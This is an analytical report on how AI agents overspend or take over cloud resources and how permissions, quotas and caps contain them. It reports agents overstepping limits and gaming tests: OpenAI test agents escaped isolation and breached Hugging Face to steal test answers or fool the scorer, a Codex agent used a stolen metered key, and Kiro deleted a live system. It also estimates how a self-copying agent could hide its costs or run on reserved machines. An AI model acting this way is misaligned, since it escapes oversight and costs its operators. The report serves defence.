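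*Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (2025) proposes that an outside service should be able to verify that it is dealing with an AI agent, that the agent acts for a specific person, and that it has permission for the action in question. The person would issue a digital authorisation, much as people already let a calendar application read their appointments. *Provable Authority* (2026) describes related work that would give each running AI system an identifier linked to an accountable party. If such identifiers came into general use, the provider's records in June could name the agent and the engineer as well as Tarnbrook.

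*Provable Authority* also makes its own proposal, which goes beyond identity. Before an agent acts, the system would check the action against per-transaction and total limits, reserve the necessary amount, and only then issue a single-use credential. Forty small requests could no longer pass one by one without being counted toward the total.

Of the efforts described here, AWS's are the furthest along in deployment. Its temporary credentials, permission ceilings and MCP labels are available now, while identities for individual agents are newer. Biometric Update's *AWS, Seon and Authsignal introduce new tools to identify, authenticate AI agents* describes a preview that distinguishes agents sharing one role and attributes actions to each in the logs, though it supports only two AWS services so far. ITPro's *Trust and security top of mind* reports that at its December 2026 conference AWS announced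 "IAM for Agents", which is to give every agent and sub-agent a verifiable identity. Other cloud providers' permission systems differ in their details.

### Are permissions the real gate?

There is a good case that permissions provide the control people expect from identity checks. They apply when the agent requests a machine and can block the request, whatever the agent's motive. A rule limiting Tarnbrook's agent to one region would have stopped the forty machines in June, and the same rule on the developer's leaked key would have restricted the agent that found the key in September.

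However, the customer writes the rules, and a careless customer can make them too permissive. Even a careful customer has to let the agent do its job, and the permission that allows a useful experiment also allows a wasteful one of the same size.

Mandiant, Google's security business, has shown how an agent can misuse permissions it legitimately holds. Help Net Security's *One runaway AI agent racked up a $50,000 cloud bill* describes a test in which Mandiant persuaded a company's internal assistant that it was taking part in an authorised security exercise. The testers gave the assistant a token for a repository they controlled on GitHub, a site the company had approved, and it copied sensitive code there. In a separate case with no attacker, an accounting agent got stuck in a loop and made more than 15,000 calls in under an hour, at a total cost of about $50,000. Each call cost only about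 $3.30, so a rule that checked calls one at a time would have been unlikely to flag them.

Permissions also don't limit the purpose they're used for. AWS recommends a design in which the services that hold the data enforce the requesting user's own permissions, so a manipulated agent can't fetch what the user couldn't see. Help Net Security's *AWS limits AI agents’ data access, even when manipulated* (2026) gives the example of sales staff who can't use a shared agent to read finance records. This design protects data well, but it would have helped Tarnbrook much less, because the engineer was entitled to start machines and the problem was how many the agent started and why.

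Permissions restrain an agent only while it keeps to the credentials it was given. NIST warns that even a tightly limited agent may exploit a software flaw or find a forgotten credential with wider powers. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had done something similar during a test. According to TechTarget's *When AI agents go rogue* (2026), they used a previously unknown flaw to leave their isolated test environment, then broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to look for the test answers. Hugging Face had not given the models any permissions.

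## When an agent arrives from outside in an organisation's infrastructure

Narrow roles, approvals and labels help a company manage an agent it knows it has. In September Tarnbrook doesn't know that an agent has found the developer's key, so it is in much the same position as Hugging Face was when OpenAI's agents arrived.

In June an engineer gave the agent a job and a deadline, so somebody would at least look at the results on Monday. The September agent has no job at Tarnbrook, and nobody is waiting for its work or able to tell it to stop. Tarnbrook controls the program that runs its own agent, so it can end that program or read back what the agent did. The September agent's program may be running on a computer Tarnbrook doesn't know about, in which case the company can only take away the keys and machines the program is using.

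No manager has budgeted for this agent, so none is checking its costs against a budget. But once somebody opens the bill, the case is clearer than it was in June, when the engineer could have defended the forty machines as an expensive experiment. In September no employee can account for them, and a message to all staff would probably establish that within a day.

The provider still sees a verified customer and a valid key. What else it could notice depends on what the agent takes from its host, and that depends mostly on where the agent's model runs.

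### Borrowed access or a full copy

If the agent finds the key that Tarnbrook uses to call a hosted model, it can use the same model at Tarnbrook's expense, and its own program needs only a cheap server. The agent doesn't start any AI chips in the account, and the main trace is a rise in model charges. An agent of this kind depends on the model's provider, which can cancel the key or refuse abusive requests. The agent would then have to find another key.

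An agent could instead copy its model's weights to the host's machines and run the model there. This takes far more hardware, but no model provider can switch the copy off. The host or its cloud provider has to stop the machine itself. The agent can download the weights if the developer has published them, as with GLM-5.2, but it or an accomplice must steal them if the developer keeps them secret, as OpenAI does with its leading models.

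### The footprint of one copy

Suppose a model has 1.05 trillion parameters, the numbers that make up its weights. Rounding each parameter to 4 bits, which somewhat reduces quality, brings the weights to 1.05 trillion × 4 ÷ 8 = 525 billion bytes, or 525 GB. A machine with eight AI processors of 80 GB each has 640 GB of memory, so the weights fit and leave about 115 GB, which the model needs as working memory for the text it is processing. Long documents and simultaneous conversations use more of this space, but a single copy of the weights can run more than one agent as long as there is enough memory.

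Less rounding means more machines. At the $30 an hour assumed for each of Tarnbrook's machines, thirty days of continuous running would cost:

| Bits per parameter | Size of the weights | Machines needed | Cost of 30 days | Compared with Tarnbrook's $60,000 bill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 525 GB | 1 | $21,600 | 36% |
| 8 | 1,050 GB | 2 | $43,200 | 72% |
| 16 | 2,100 GB | 4 | $86,400 | 144% |

In 2024, Greenblatt guessed a much higher number for a large model, eight to twelve machines. Eight of these machines hold 5,120 GB, enough for about 2.5 trillion parameters at 16 bits each, so the gap is explained by the size of the model and how much rounding of its parameters the agent will accept.

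Anyone at Tarnbrook who read the bill would probably notice an extra $21,600. For a customer that spends $5 million a month, the same copy adds 0.4%, or less than 1% at twice the hourly price. Normal changes in spending on a large company's projects could hide an increase that small.

A copy of the agent running on one of Tarnbrook's four reserved machines would not increase the bill, and engineers might notice only that their daytime jobs had slowed down.

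Moving the weights isn't much of an obstacle inside a data centre. Transferring 525 GB takes about 70 minutes over a one-gigabit-per-second connection and about seven minutes over a ten-gigabit one. The amount of data is still conspicuous, about ten million times the 50 KB of text files that make up an OpenClaw agent.

### Criminals on other people's machines

People were stealing computing power before agents could. They often use it to mine cryptocurrency, running a processor to earn digital coins while its owner pays for the electricity or cloud time. In a newer variety, known as LLMjacking, they steal access to an AI model. Help Net Security's *Hackers hijack exposed AI models to launch cyberattacks at victims’ expense* (2026) describes an attack tool that combines the two.

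In summer 2026 the security company Symantec ran a honeypot, a decoy that looked like an unprotected AI service. The operators of the attack tool mistook the decoy for a real model and sent it their complete instructions. They wanted the model to search for new victims, steal databases and credentials, and install mining software. It could take up to 100,000 steps without asking a person for approval. The operators also gave it about 74 tools.

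These operators gain anonymity as well as free computing power. A model provider could ban them for abuse if they opened their own account, but they avoid this by working through a stranger's account or server.

While Symantec was monitoring it, the decoy received more than 127,000 outside requests from tens of thousands of addresses. Most were searches for exposed models, attempts to use stolen keys, or probes for configuration files. This is good evidence that a carelessly exposed model attracts attention quickly. It isn't evidence of how often such thefts succeed, what they cost per day or how long they last, because the decoy had no unsuspecting owner and never carried out the instructions.

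The runaway accounting agent cost its owner $3.30 a call. At that rate, 100,000 steps would cost $330,000. At three cents a call, they would cost $3,000, which a busy company might pay without questioning it.

Cryptocurrency miners are a useful precedent for agents that try to run on a host's hardware, but miners can use far more kinds of machine. A day after the first instructions arrived, Symantec's decoy received another request, to decode a script that would have installed a miner, apparently on servers that handle home security cameras. A miner can earn something on a machine like that, but a 525 GB model can't run on it, so an agent that needs to keep a large model running has to find the kind of hardware that AI companies rent.

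### Hugging Face, July 2026

The July intrusion into Hugging Face is the best-documented case of agents arriving in another organisation's systems. OpenAI had deployed the agents to test their hacking skills, so they were deployed agents at OpenAI and arrived agents at Hugging Face.

Two participants in the 2024 forum debate about renting AI chips, Wijk and Greenblatt, later investigated the agents' behaviour with Ajeya Cotra of METR. They worked at OpenAI's offices for six days in total and took no payment, though OpenAI could redact non-public information. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents that should have been isolated from one another exchanged messages on an improvised board, and that about 700 of them joined the attack.

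Hugging Face's forensic timeline, quoted in Schneier on Security's *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (2026), covers about 17,600 actions between 9 and 13 July. The agents spent the early part of this period gaining a position outside OpenAI. They then spent about two and a half days inside Hugging Face's systems, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *How an OpenAI Agent Breached Hugging Face*, and found new ways in when defenders closed old ones.

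OpenAI's technical report says the agents ran commands on 41 of the workers, or processing programs, behind Hugging Face's dataset service. They took full control of at least one machine and downloaded four private code repositories. Within 13 hours of running code on a single worker, they had administrator-level access across several clusters, which are groups of machines managed together. According to Hugging Face's timeline, the only customer content they reached was five datasets that seemed connected with the test.

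The agents also started workloads on two connected clusters. This is probably the closest they came to taking a host's computing power, but they seem to have wanted further access rather than somewhere to run a model. Hugging Face concluded that they were trying to steal the test's solutions. Wijk and colleagues think the agents mainly wanted to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked so they could fool it. On either account, Hugging Face's machines were useful to them only for passing the test.

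The agents still depended on OpenAI to keep running. By the morning of 12 July many of their test runs had ended, including those of every central coordinator the investigators identified, and activity at Hugging Face fell sharply. The investigators attribute the fall both to the runs ending and to a shortage of useful results. If an agent had been running a copy of itself at Hugging Face, that copy would have continued after the agent's test run at OpenAI ended.

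### The host noticed first

Hugging Face noticed the intrusion before OpenAI did. The company reported in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, that its own anomaly detection had flagged the intrusion. It then closed the route the agents had used, revoked credentials and rebuilt the affected machines. It also changed its alerts so that a serious one reaches a responder within minutes on any day of the week. The main attack took place over a weekend, so this change suggests Hugging Face thought its weekend response had been too slow.

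At that point the company knew that an autonomous agent system had attacked it, but not which model the system used. Its investigators first tried to analyse the attack with commercial AI models, but safety filters blocked their requests because they contained real attack commands. The investigators then switched to GLM-5.2, running on Hugging Face's own machines, and completed analysis within hours that would normally have taken days.

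OpenAI had seen warning signs earlier. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert about an agent test, and on-call staff advised that the test could continue. On 5 July OpenAI took a compromised internal system offline, then resumed testing two days later. It discovered the Hugging Face attack only after detecting suspicious agent activity inside OpenAI on 19 July, six days after the attack had ended.

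Those agents had gained administrator access to part of OpenAI's own cloud infrastructure. They used credentials they found there to create load balancers, which direct internet traffic to machines, in OpenAI's public cloud environment. Deployed agents have therefore created cloud resources in their principal's account without permission. On 20 July OpenAI's responders removed 22 administrator accounts the models had created.

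As a Hugging Face customer, OpenAI asked the company on 17 July whether the intrusion had affected OpenAI's data. Neither company yet knew that OpenAI's agents were responsible. Better identity documents for OpenAI's customer account would not have revealed this, because the agents had used other people's credentials. The companies made the connection on 20 July, when they compared evidence and found the same stolen credentials, outside storage account and OpenAI server name in both investigations.

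A host can detect an unfamiliar agent before the agent's principal does. But Hugging Face is a technology company with a security team and its own AI models for analysing attacks. A haulage planner with a few engineers, like Tarnbrook, would probably need its cloud provider or an outside firm to do the same work.

### The endpoint that anyone could use

The agents attacked Hugging Face from another organisation's cloud environment, not directly from OpenAI. The environment was hosted by Modal Labs, which rents out computing power. One of Modal's customers had put an application online that ran anyone's code without requiring a password or key. Akshat Bubna, Modal's chief technology officer, confirmed that the agent had used the application, according to Axios' *OpenAI's agents hacked second account during model testing* (2026).

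The agent gained full control inside the customer's container, a walled-off space for running one application, and used it as a relay and a base for the attack. Modal's *a note on the hugging face agent incident* says that the agent never got beyond that container and that no other customer's work was affected. OpenAI also reports that the agent did not compromise the platform itself.

Modal had no break-in to detect on its own platform, and its customer had presumably passed whatever checks Modal makes. Tarnbrook's provider in September could at least ask whether a key's user was authorised. Here the agent needed no key, because the customer's application was running strangers' code, as it was built to do. Modal says public access without authentication is never the default. It advises customers to require authentication and restrict which outside addresses their programs can contact.

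According to a commentary in the National Law Review, a customer's weak configuration can contribute to the problem even when nobody has hacked the platform. A cloud company can therefore be right that its defences held even though one of its customers is hosting an attacker.

The agents also used other people's accounts. In an update on 28 July, OpenAI (2026) reported that its models had used publicly exposed credentials to enter four accounts on four outside services during the incident. They used one account as a relay and another to store data, and only read the contents of the other two. None of this needed a machine with eight AI processors, so limits on renting AI chips would have done little to stop it.

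### How close agents are to keeping a copy running

We found no source that shows an agent sustaining a copy of itself on a host organisation's account. There could be cases that aren't public, since a host can't report a copy it hasn't noticed. But OpenAI was still paying to run the July agents, despite all the access they gained.

Sourbut (2026), in *Clarifying types of rogue AI activity*, distinguishes breaking in, breaking out, full escape and insider infiltration, which people tend to confuse. Breaking in means gaining unauthorised access to a system, by technical means or by trickery. He thinks agents have already broken in and broken out, while full escape and insider infiltration remain hypothetical, though perhaps not far off. The July agents broke out of OpenAI's test environment and into Hugging Face. On a natural reading of his terms, a copy that kept itself running in Tarnbrook's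 account without its developer's help would be much closer to full escape.

After a break-in like July's, the agents' principal can help the host by ending the test. If a copy had fully escaped, nobody outside the host could shut it down that way, and the host would have to find every machine it was running on.

Anthropic tested part of what full escape would require in a study published on 12 October 2026. The researchers divided replication into steps: a model finds a target, gains the right to run code there, transfers the weights, starts the model on the new device, and tries to repeat the process. They used open-weight models and cheap Android television boxes. Mint's *AI Models May No Longer Need Data Centres To Self-Replicate* reports that models with fewer than 30 billion parameters could already complete many of the steps.

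Centrum.cz's *Umělá inteligence jako domácí virus* gives details that are less dramatic than that headline. A model with 9 billion parameters prepared itself to run on eight of nine types of hardware, but took between 28 and 51 hours. A model with 26 billion parameters didn't fit on one box and had to be spread over fifteen. Only GLM-5.2 completed the whole cycle, on simulated devices with an entry point that required no authentication. Anthropic acknowledges that it has not publicly shown a model spreading by itself among real household devices.

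One result suggests that this could change fairly quickly. When the 9-billion-parameter model passed notes from one generation to the next, its success rate at setting itself up rose from 45% to between 61% and 84%. The copies learned from earlier failures without anyone retraining the model.

Anthropic also estimated that a very large network of hijacked household devices could hold about 133,000 copies of a small model, with a combined computing power of at most about 40 H100 chips, or five machines with eight chips each. If Tarnbrook's machines are of this type, the forty that its agent rented in June had eight times the computing power of the whole network. Household devices have no cloud provider or identity check to get past, but one badly protected company account would be far more useful to an agent that needs to do demanding work.

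A much more alarming forecast came in September from Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, who wrote that within six to twelve months a more capable swarm of agents could take over the internet with a persistent botnet, a network of hijacked machines. IBTimes UK's *Rogue AI Agents Spark Cyber Fears* discusses this warning alongside the disruptions of November 2026 at Microsoft, JPMorgan Chase and the US Federal Aviation Administration. The organisations attributed these to a network-capacity problem, a software bug and a router installation. The US Homeland Security Secretary had mentioned a contact's theory that superintelligence might be to blame, but no evidence has connected the disruptions to malicious activity.

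### Smaller cloud companies as targets

An agent looking for machines with eight AI processors would find many at "neoclouds", newer cloud companies that specialise in renting out AI chips. In September 2026 Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI and Safe Superintelligence, warned that these companies have limited cybersecurity. He wrote that the next time agents go rogue, "they’ll try taking over a neocloud to run more copies", according to Asianet Newsable. He urged neoclouds to strengthen their defences and firms with strong cybersecurity models to help them.

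Sutskever's claim about motive goes beyond what happened in July, when the agents were trying to pass a test and showed little sign of trying to run more copies. His claim about the target is easier to defend. The footprint calculation shows why a neocloud would be a useful target for an agent trying to run more copies, and these companies are growing fast. CoreWeave, one of the largest, reported revenue of $2.58 billion for the second quarter of 2026, about 110% more than a year earlier.

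Whether neoclouds are unusually weak is harder to establish. CoreWeave says it builds security into its cloud, and Nebius, a competitor, has brought in the security company CrowdStrike. But *Cybersecurity Monday* (Nanos, Cloutier and colleagues, 2026) lists recent breaches at Lightning AI and Fireworks, two smaller companies that provide AI infrastructure, and the loss of customers' keys at Railway, a hosting company. It doesn't say that agents were responsible. The list also includes a breach of the US Air Force's Cloud One, so the problem isn't limited to smaller companies.

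Taking over a neocloud would be worse than taking over Tarnbrook's account. An agent with a leaked key can do only what that key permits, and the provider can still stop it. If it controlled the provider's own management systems, it might start machines under any customer's name or none. It might also be able to change the permissions and quotas that would otherwise limit it, because those are settings in the same systems.

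## Spending limits and quotas

An agent that holds only an ordinary customer's key normally can't change the account's limits, and those limits apply however the agent got the key. If Tarnbrook's quota had been ten machines, the provider would have refused the eleventh in both June and September, without having to work out who or what had requested it.

But people use the word "limit" for several quite different settings, and some of them don't stop anything.

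### Alerts, caps, quotas and balances

A budget alert is a notice the provider sends when recorded spending passes a set amount. The machines keep running until somebody reads the notice and acts. A hard cap halts further use. AWS also offers an intermediate option called a budget action, which can automatically apply a restriction the customer chose in advance, but AWS triggers it from the same billing records as the alert.

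A quota limits the number of machines, processors or requests rather than the amount of money spent. The service checks each request against the quota when it arrives, so it doesn't need billing records. But a quota limits only the rate of spending, not the total. Even ten machines at $30 an hour each would cost $216,000 over thirty days.

With a prepaid balance, the customer pays first and use stops when the money runs out. Many customers don't want their services to stop, so they let the provider charge their card again whenever the balance gets low. The balance then does little to limit spending unless the refills are also capped.

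A fixed subscription works rather like prepayment. *GPT-5.6*, a post on OpenAI's forum, describes a session of about 25,000 calls in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, on 29 July 2026. The user thinks the program was stuck in a restart loop. The session produced nothing and used up the whole allowance, which the user had already paid for.

A customer can apply some of these limits to a single key as well as to a whole account. Forcepoint, a data security company, recommends separate budgets for each key, user and team, according to TechRadar's *Cloud and AI bills looking a bit high?* If Tarnbrook's agent has its own key and cap, the cap can cut off the agent without interrupting route planning.

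AWS announced a cap of this kind at its December 2026 conference, for customers who call AI models through its Bedrock service. The new Bedrock Gateway gives each user, group or application a dollar budget. Matt Garman, the chief executive, said the budget is "enforced before a request ever gets to the model" (Goldstuck, *AWS re:Invent*). Customers can choose an alert or an automatic stop, and can see their spending within minutes.

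The gateway covers only calls to models, so it wouldn't have stopped the forty machines in June. It would be more useful in September if the agent used Tarnbrook's key to call a hosted model. Even then, Tarnbrook would have to make sure the key worked only through the gateway.

### How old the billing records are

AWS's billing data can be up to 24 hours old, according to InfoQ's *AI Agents with Cloud Credentials Are Outrunning Billing Guardrails* (2026). AWS checks customers' budgets against this data, so an alert or a budget action can come a day after the spending that triggered it. Magnus Eriksson, a cloud architect who used to work at AWS, thinks the company should make billing at least "semi realtime".

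AWS logs the start of a machine within minutes, long before its cost appears in the billing data. Tarnbrook could have learned about its forty new machines on Friday evening if it had set up an alert for new machines as well as one for costs.

A computing job can run up a large bill in well under a day. *How a 4-Hour Overnight Fine-Tune for My Boyfriend*, a Google forum post by a student named Wang, reports a Google Cloud bill of £11,550 for a four-hour job, or nearly £2,900 an hour. The job involved no runaway agent, but a spending limit that relied on billing records more than four hours old could not have stopped it early.

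### How much the agent spends before it stops

Suppose an agent spends a steady *r* dollars an hour and an alert is set at *A* dollars. If the billing records take *d* hours to show that spending has passed *A*, and the person notified takes another *h* hours to stop the agent, the agent will have spent about *A* + *r*(*d* + *h*) dollars in total.

A spending cap of *C* dollars that relies on the same records doesn't need a person to act, but it still takes effect only after the delay *d*. An agent spending *r* dollars an hour can therefore spend about *C* + *rd* in total. If the service checks the cap before it accepts each request, the agent can spend only *C*. A quota of *Q* machines, each priced at *p* dollars an hour, doesn't limit total spending, but it keeps *r* from rising above *Qp*.

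| Type of limit | What happens when the agent reaches it | Most the agent can spend |
|---|---|---|
| Budget alert *A* | Somebody gets a notice | About *A* + *r*(*d* + *h*) |
| Cap *C*, enforced on delayed records | Use stops after the delay | About *C* + *rd* |
| Cap *C*, enforced at each request | The service refuses the next request | *C* |
| Prepaid balance *B*, without recharging and checked at each request | Use stops | *B* |
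| Quota of *Q* machines | The service refuses the next machine | *Qp* an hour, with no limit on the total |

Lowering the threshold of a billing alert often does little to limit spending. In *Good news! AWS === FML refund!*, a post on the Indie Hackers forum, an AWS customer describes setting an alert at $20 and receiving it when the bill was already $1,102. An alert at $1 would presumably have saved only about $19, because nearly all the charges accrued after the bill passed the threshold but before the customer received the alert.

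In large companies, people can take much longer to notice overspending than the billing data takes to arrive. Jacobs's *Amazon spent $1.8 million on a failed AI project* summarises a Financial Times report on overruns inside Amazon. One project, which used an AI model to match authors with product listings, cost $1.8 million, 860% over budget, and nobody noticed for five months. If the spending was fairly even, it came to about $12,000 a day, so getting the data a day sooner would have saved less than 1%. Amazon called such cases small and isolated, and said they didn't represent how its teams use AI.

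These formulas also assume that spending falls to zero once somebody presses stop. AWS's *Understanding unexpected charges* warns that Elastic Beanstalk, a service that keeps applications running, automatically relaunches resources that a customer has stopped unless the customer first shuts down the Beanstalk environment. A cap enforced at each request can also overshoot, because the provider doesn't know the full price of a model call until the model finishes its answer. The provider must either reserve the highest possible price in advance or accept that calls already under way may exceed the limit. With fifty calls in progress at $3.30 each, the excess would be at most $165.

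At Tarnbrook, an alert set at the usual monthly bill of $60,000 would have come too late. If the company normally spends $2,000 a day, it would have spent about $9,500 that month by 6 p.m. on Friday 5 June. The forty added machines raised spending to about $1,283 an hour, so the monthly total would have passed $60,000 at about 9:20 a.m. on Sunday. If the records were a day old, the alert would have arrived at about 9:20 a.m. on Monday, after the agent had spent its $72,000.

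A daily threshold of $3,000 would have worked better. The account would have passed it at about 7:10 on Friday evening. Even with a full day's delay, the notice would have arrived on Saturday evening, when the machines had cost about $30,000, still half of Tarnbrook's normal monthly bill.

A quota limits how much money a company can lose before anyone responds. If Tarnbrook can accept a loss of $10,000 and nobody is likely to react for 60 hours over a weekend, it can allow five extra machines. At $30 an hour each, they would cost at most $9,000 in that time. Tarnbrook had instead left its quota at the level an earlier project needed. This mistake is probably common, because people request an increase when they need one but rarely think to reverse it.

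### The agent that scanned a hobby network

In May 2026 an AI agent ran up a bill of $6,531.30 on AWS while preparing to scan DN42, a network on which hobbyists practise the techniques used to run the internet's backbone. *AI Agent Bankrupted Their Operator While Trying to Scan DN42* (Lan Tian, 2026) describes the incident from the network's side. On 9 May the agent asked DN42's administrators to register it, explaining that its user had set a deadline for the following week, when its AWS key would expire.

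The operator had given the agent full access to the AWS account. According to InfoQ, the agent decided it needed five machines with 48 virtual processors each, load balancers, and Lambda functions (small programs that AWS runs on demand). The setup was meant to scan at 20 gigabits a second, with spare capacity in case something failed. DN42 participants estimated that a $5-a-month server would have been enough.

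The agent defined its machines in a template, a file from which AWS builds a set of resources, and then applied the template repeatedly, creating duplicates. The operator noticed about a day later, when AWS charged the card. AWS later reduced the bill to $1,894. According to the chat logs, the operator concluded that "next time a better agent is needed".

The first five machines account for only around 4% of the bill. AWS's *EC2 RHEL Pricing*, a price list for one of its Chinese regions, gives about 10.98 yuan an hour for the 32-processor machine in the same family, including a commercial version of Linux. Prices in that family rise roughly in proportion to size, so the 48-processor machine should cost about 16.5 yuan an hour, or $2.35 at seven yuan to the dollar. Five of them would cost about $280 a day. If the bill were for machines alone, the account would have needed some 23 sets of five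 running for 24 hours.

The load balancers, functions and outgoing data must also have added to the bill, though InfoQ doesn't give each one's share. Outgoing data may have been a large part. At an assumed nine cents a gigabyte, sending 20 gigabits a second would cost $810 an hour, and eight hours of that would explain the whole bill. Lan Tian also writes about wasting the agent's outgoing AWS traffic.

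A quota of 64 virtual processors would have allowed only one of the machines. A policy against large machine types, which the AWS consultant Tobias Schmidt recommends for accounts that agents use, would have blocked them all. But neither limit restricts data charges, and the bound *Qp* applies only to what the quota counts.

The account spent an average of $272 an hour, so at that rate a limit that acted on eight-hour-old data would have allowed about $2,200 of overspending. But the average doesn't reflect that the agent kept adding duplicates. If hourly spending rose steadily from zero over the 24 hours, it reached $544 by the end, and the next eight hours would have cost at least $4,350.

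The expiring key would have been a poor safeguard. A week of spending at the average rate comes to nearly $46,000, and letting a key expire or withdrawing it doesn't switch off machines that are already running.

### A stolen key and a runaway loop

InfoQ also reports a case closer to what happened to Tarnbrook in September. A three-person agency normally paid AWS $10 to $15 a month. Attackers took access keys from one of its machines and used them to call Claude models through Bedrock, which cost $14,000 in one day. The agency had been experimenting with a chatbot that used a cheap model and should have cost less than $100. But the keys gave full access to Bedrock, and in 2025 AWS had removed the switch customers used to enable each model, so every model was available by default.

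The thieves didn't need to start any machines, so a quota on machines would not have stopped them. A limit on which models the key could call would have reduced the loss, and a hard cap of $100 on the key would have stopped the theft almost immediately. One practitioner who commented on the case thought a budget action might take hours to apply, by which time the thieves could have spent the whole $14,000.

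Mandiant's accounting agent spent about $50,000 in under an hour while stuck in a loop. That is about $14 a second, nearly 200 times the average rate of the agent in the DN42 case. The table shows what each case would cost during a delay if spending continued at its average rate.

| Case | Dollars per hour | Ten minutes | Eight hours | 24 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hobby-network agent | 272 | $45 | $2,200 | $6,500 |
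| Stolen Bedrock key | 583 | $97 | $4,700 | $14,000 |
| Tarnbrook's forty machines | 1,200 | $200 | $9,600 | $28,800 |
| Mandiant's accounting agent | 50,000 | $8,300 | $400,000 | $1,200,000 |

Billing alerts are tolerable for the case in the first row but useless for the one in the last. Even with an instant alert and an engineer who reacted within ten minutes, Mandiant's client, or whoever owned the agent, would have lost about $8,300. The loop stopped within the hour, either on its own or because somebody intervened, so the $400,000 is a projection. It still shows that a company can't rely on a budget that updates a few times a day to control an agent like this.

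A quota on requests would have helped more. The agent made about 250 calls a minute. If the company had allowed only 20 a minute, the loop would have cost about $4,000 an hour, and an alert would have had time to reach somebody. Requests that cost a few dollars each need a much lower quota than requests that cost a fraction of a cent, so a company can't safely copy a quota from one service to another.

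### When the agent finds another way to pay

*My codex session hit its subscription limit* (dev112, 2026) describes a coding agent that reached its subscription limit in July 2026 and found another way to continue. The developer had divided a large job of analysing images and videos among ten Codex sessions on a fixed subscription, each with instructions to keep working until its share was complete.

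One session used up its allowance, and OpenAI's program displayed a message giving the date on which the limit would reset. During the session, the agent had also written several programs that called OpenAI's models through the metered interface, where the customer pays for each request. These programs took a key from the settings file for the developer's own application, which was in the folder where the agent was working. The file also contained a Google key, and the programs could switch to Google if OpenAI's service was unavailable.

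On 19 July the programs made 1,917 requests to OpenAI and used about 62 million tokens, the fragments of text AI companies charge for. This cost roughly $453, or 24 cents a request. OpenAI automatically topped up the developer's balance three times, for a total of $329.25. Google also charged for its models, but the developer's live application used the same Google key, so nobody could separate the agent's share from ordinary use.

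The developer had set a monthly spending limit of $600, with alerts at 80% and 100%, and had capped automatic recharges at $600. The July bill was $812.47, 35% over the limit. It isn't clear why, but OpenAI may have enforced the limit late, counted something slightly different from the final bill, or treated the limit as advice. According to dev112, the limit worked in practice as a notification. The name of the setting doesn't show whether a provider's limit is a hard cap, so a customer who wants to know should probably test it with a small amount and a harmless job.

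This is one person's account, although it is supported by a billing export, invoices and a transcript of the session. OpenAI's support staff also confirmed that the company charges separately from the subscription when Codex runs a script that uses a customer's key.

The subscription limit did stop the session from using the subscription. But an agent with access to several ways to pay can spend up to the sum of their limits, so if one of them has no limit, the agent's total spending is unlimited. The developer's instructions had prohibited only ChatGPT's web page, and hadn't mentioned the metered interface because the developer never intended to use it.

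The metered calls didn't appear in Codex's own log because they came from separate programs that the agent had written and started. The developer found them on the billing page. A warning inside Codex that further work would cost money might have missed them too. A limit on the key would have worked whichever program made the calls, and so would keeping the key out of the agent's folder.

In the discussion under the post, another user suggested that OpenAI ask for approval before Codex moves from a subscription to metered use, with each approval covering a fixed sum for the task. dev112 preferred this to a plain confirmation box, which people would soon learn to click through. It would be a useful addition for overreach of this kind, where the agent is only trying to finish a job and nobody has told it that money matters.

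### Misuse within the limit

A limit has to leave room for normal variation, and an agent can use that room. Suppose Tarnbrook caps its monthly spending at 20% above normal. In a quiet month that leaves $12,000, enough to run a $30-an-hour machine for nearly 17 days. For a company that spends $5 million a month, the same margin is $1 million, enough to run 46 such machines all month. Each could hold the 525 GB model described earlier.

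A limit also applies to one customer at a time, so an agent that spread its machines over thirty companies' accounts could spend up to the limit in each. Limits are more reliable against mistakes than against an agent trying to keep itself running, because such an agent could stay just below any limit it knew about, while an agent that only wanted to finish a forecast would have no reason to do so.

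Committed capacity is a larger gap, because using it adds nothing to the bill. At $30 an hour each, Tarnbrook's four reserved machines provide $1,440 worth of computing every twelve-hour night, and an agent could use all of it without setting off a spending alert. A quota on new machines wouldn't help either, because these are already running. Researchers have reported a similar case, in which an experimental agent called ROME diverted the processors it was training on to mine cryptocurrency.

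The remedy is to limit hours as well as dollars. Tarnbrook could allow the agent 20 machine-hours a week on the reserved machines and have its scheduling software refuse any more. This works only if every job must go through the scheduler, and the agent could bypass it by starting a copy of itself directly on a machine. AI companies are the most exposed because they reserve very many AI chips and would hardly notice the loss of a few.

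None of the bounds holds if the agent's role lets it edit the budget or request a larger quota. Tarnbrook couldn't count on the provider to refuse, because the provider may well approve a request from a verified customer in good standing. Automatic recharge raises the limit without a request, so the agent shouldn't be able to turn that on either.

Finally, much of the damage that agents do requires almost no computing. *Agent-Inflicted Damage*, a report by the security company Cyera, counts 137 incidents in which agents caused real-world harm. Its text says that 65 involved deleted data or code and only 19 involved lost or wasted money, but a chart in the same report gives 69 and 10, so the categories aren't entirely firm. The report also covers only incidents that somebody reported, which aren't a random sample. On either count, money was the main harm in fewer than one case in seven, and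 some of those cases were trading losses that no limit on a cloud bill would have prevented.

One such incident affected Cost Explorer, the AWS service that customers use to see what they are spending. In December 2025, AWS engineers let the company's coding agent, Kiro, make changes to a live system, and the agent decided to delete and recreate it. The interruption lasted 13 hours, according to a Financial Times report summarised in The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system*. Amazon blamed an employee's badly configured permissions rather than the AI, and said the incident affected one service in one Chinese region.

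### Should a hard cap stop everything?

Providers don't apply hard caps to every account, even though caps work much better than alerts. The usual objection is that a cap can shut down the customer's own business. Suppose Tarnbrook had set a cap of $80,000 on its whole account, and the provider had enforced it without delay. In June the account would have reached the cap shortly before one o'clock on Monday morning. The cap would have saved about $6,100 on the forty machines, but it would also have switched off the route planning a few hours before the drivers needed it.

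A strict cap causes other problems. Storage costs money every hour, so a provider that had to stop all charges would have to delete the customer's files. An attacker with a stolen key who spent money as fast as Mandiant's accounting agent could deliberately reach Tarnbrook's cap in about an hour and a half and stop the company from operating, without touching its data. A retailer might also hit its cap through ordinary customer traffic on its busiest day of the year.

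These are good reasons not to put one cap on everything, but they are much weaker objections to a cap on the agent alone. InfoQ recommends running each agent in a separate account within the company, where strict rules don't affect anything else. Tarnbrook could have given its agent such an account with a cap of $5,000. The forecasting experiment would then have stopped a little after ten on Friday evening, and the lorries would have left on time on Monday.

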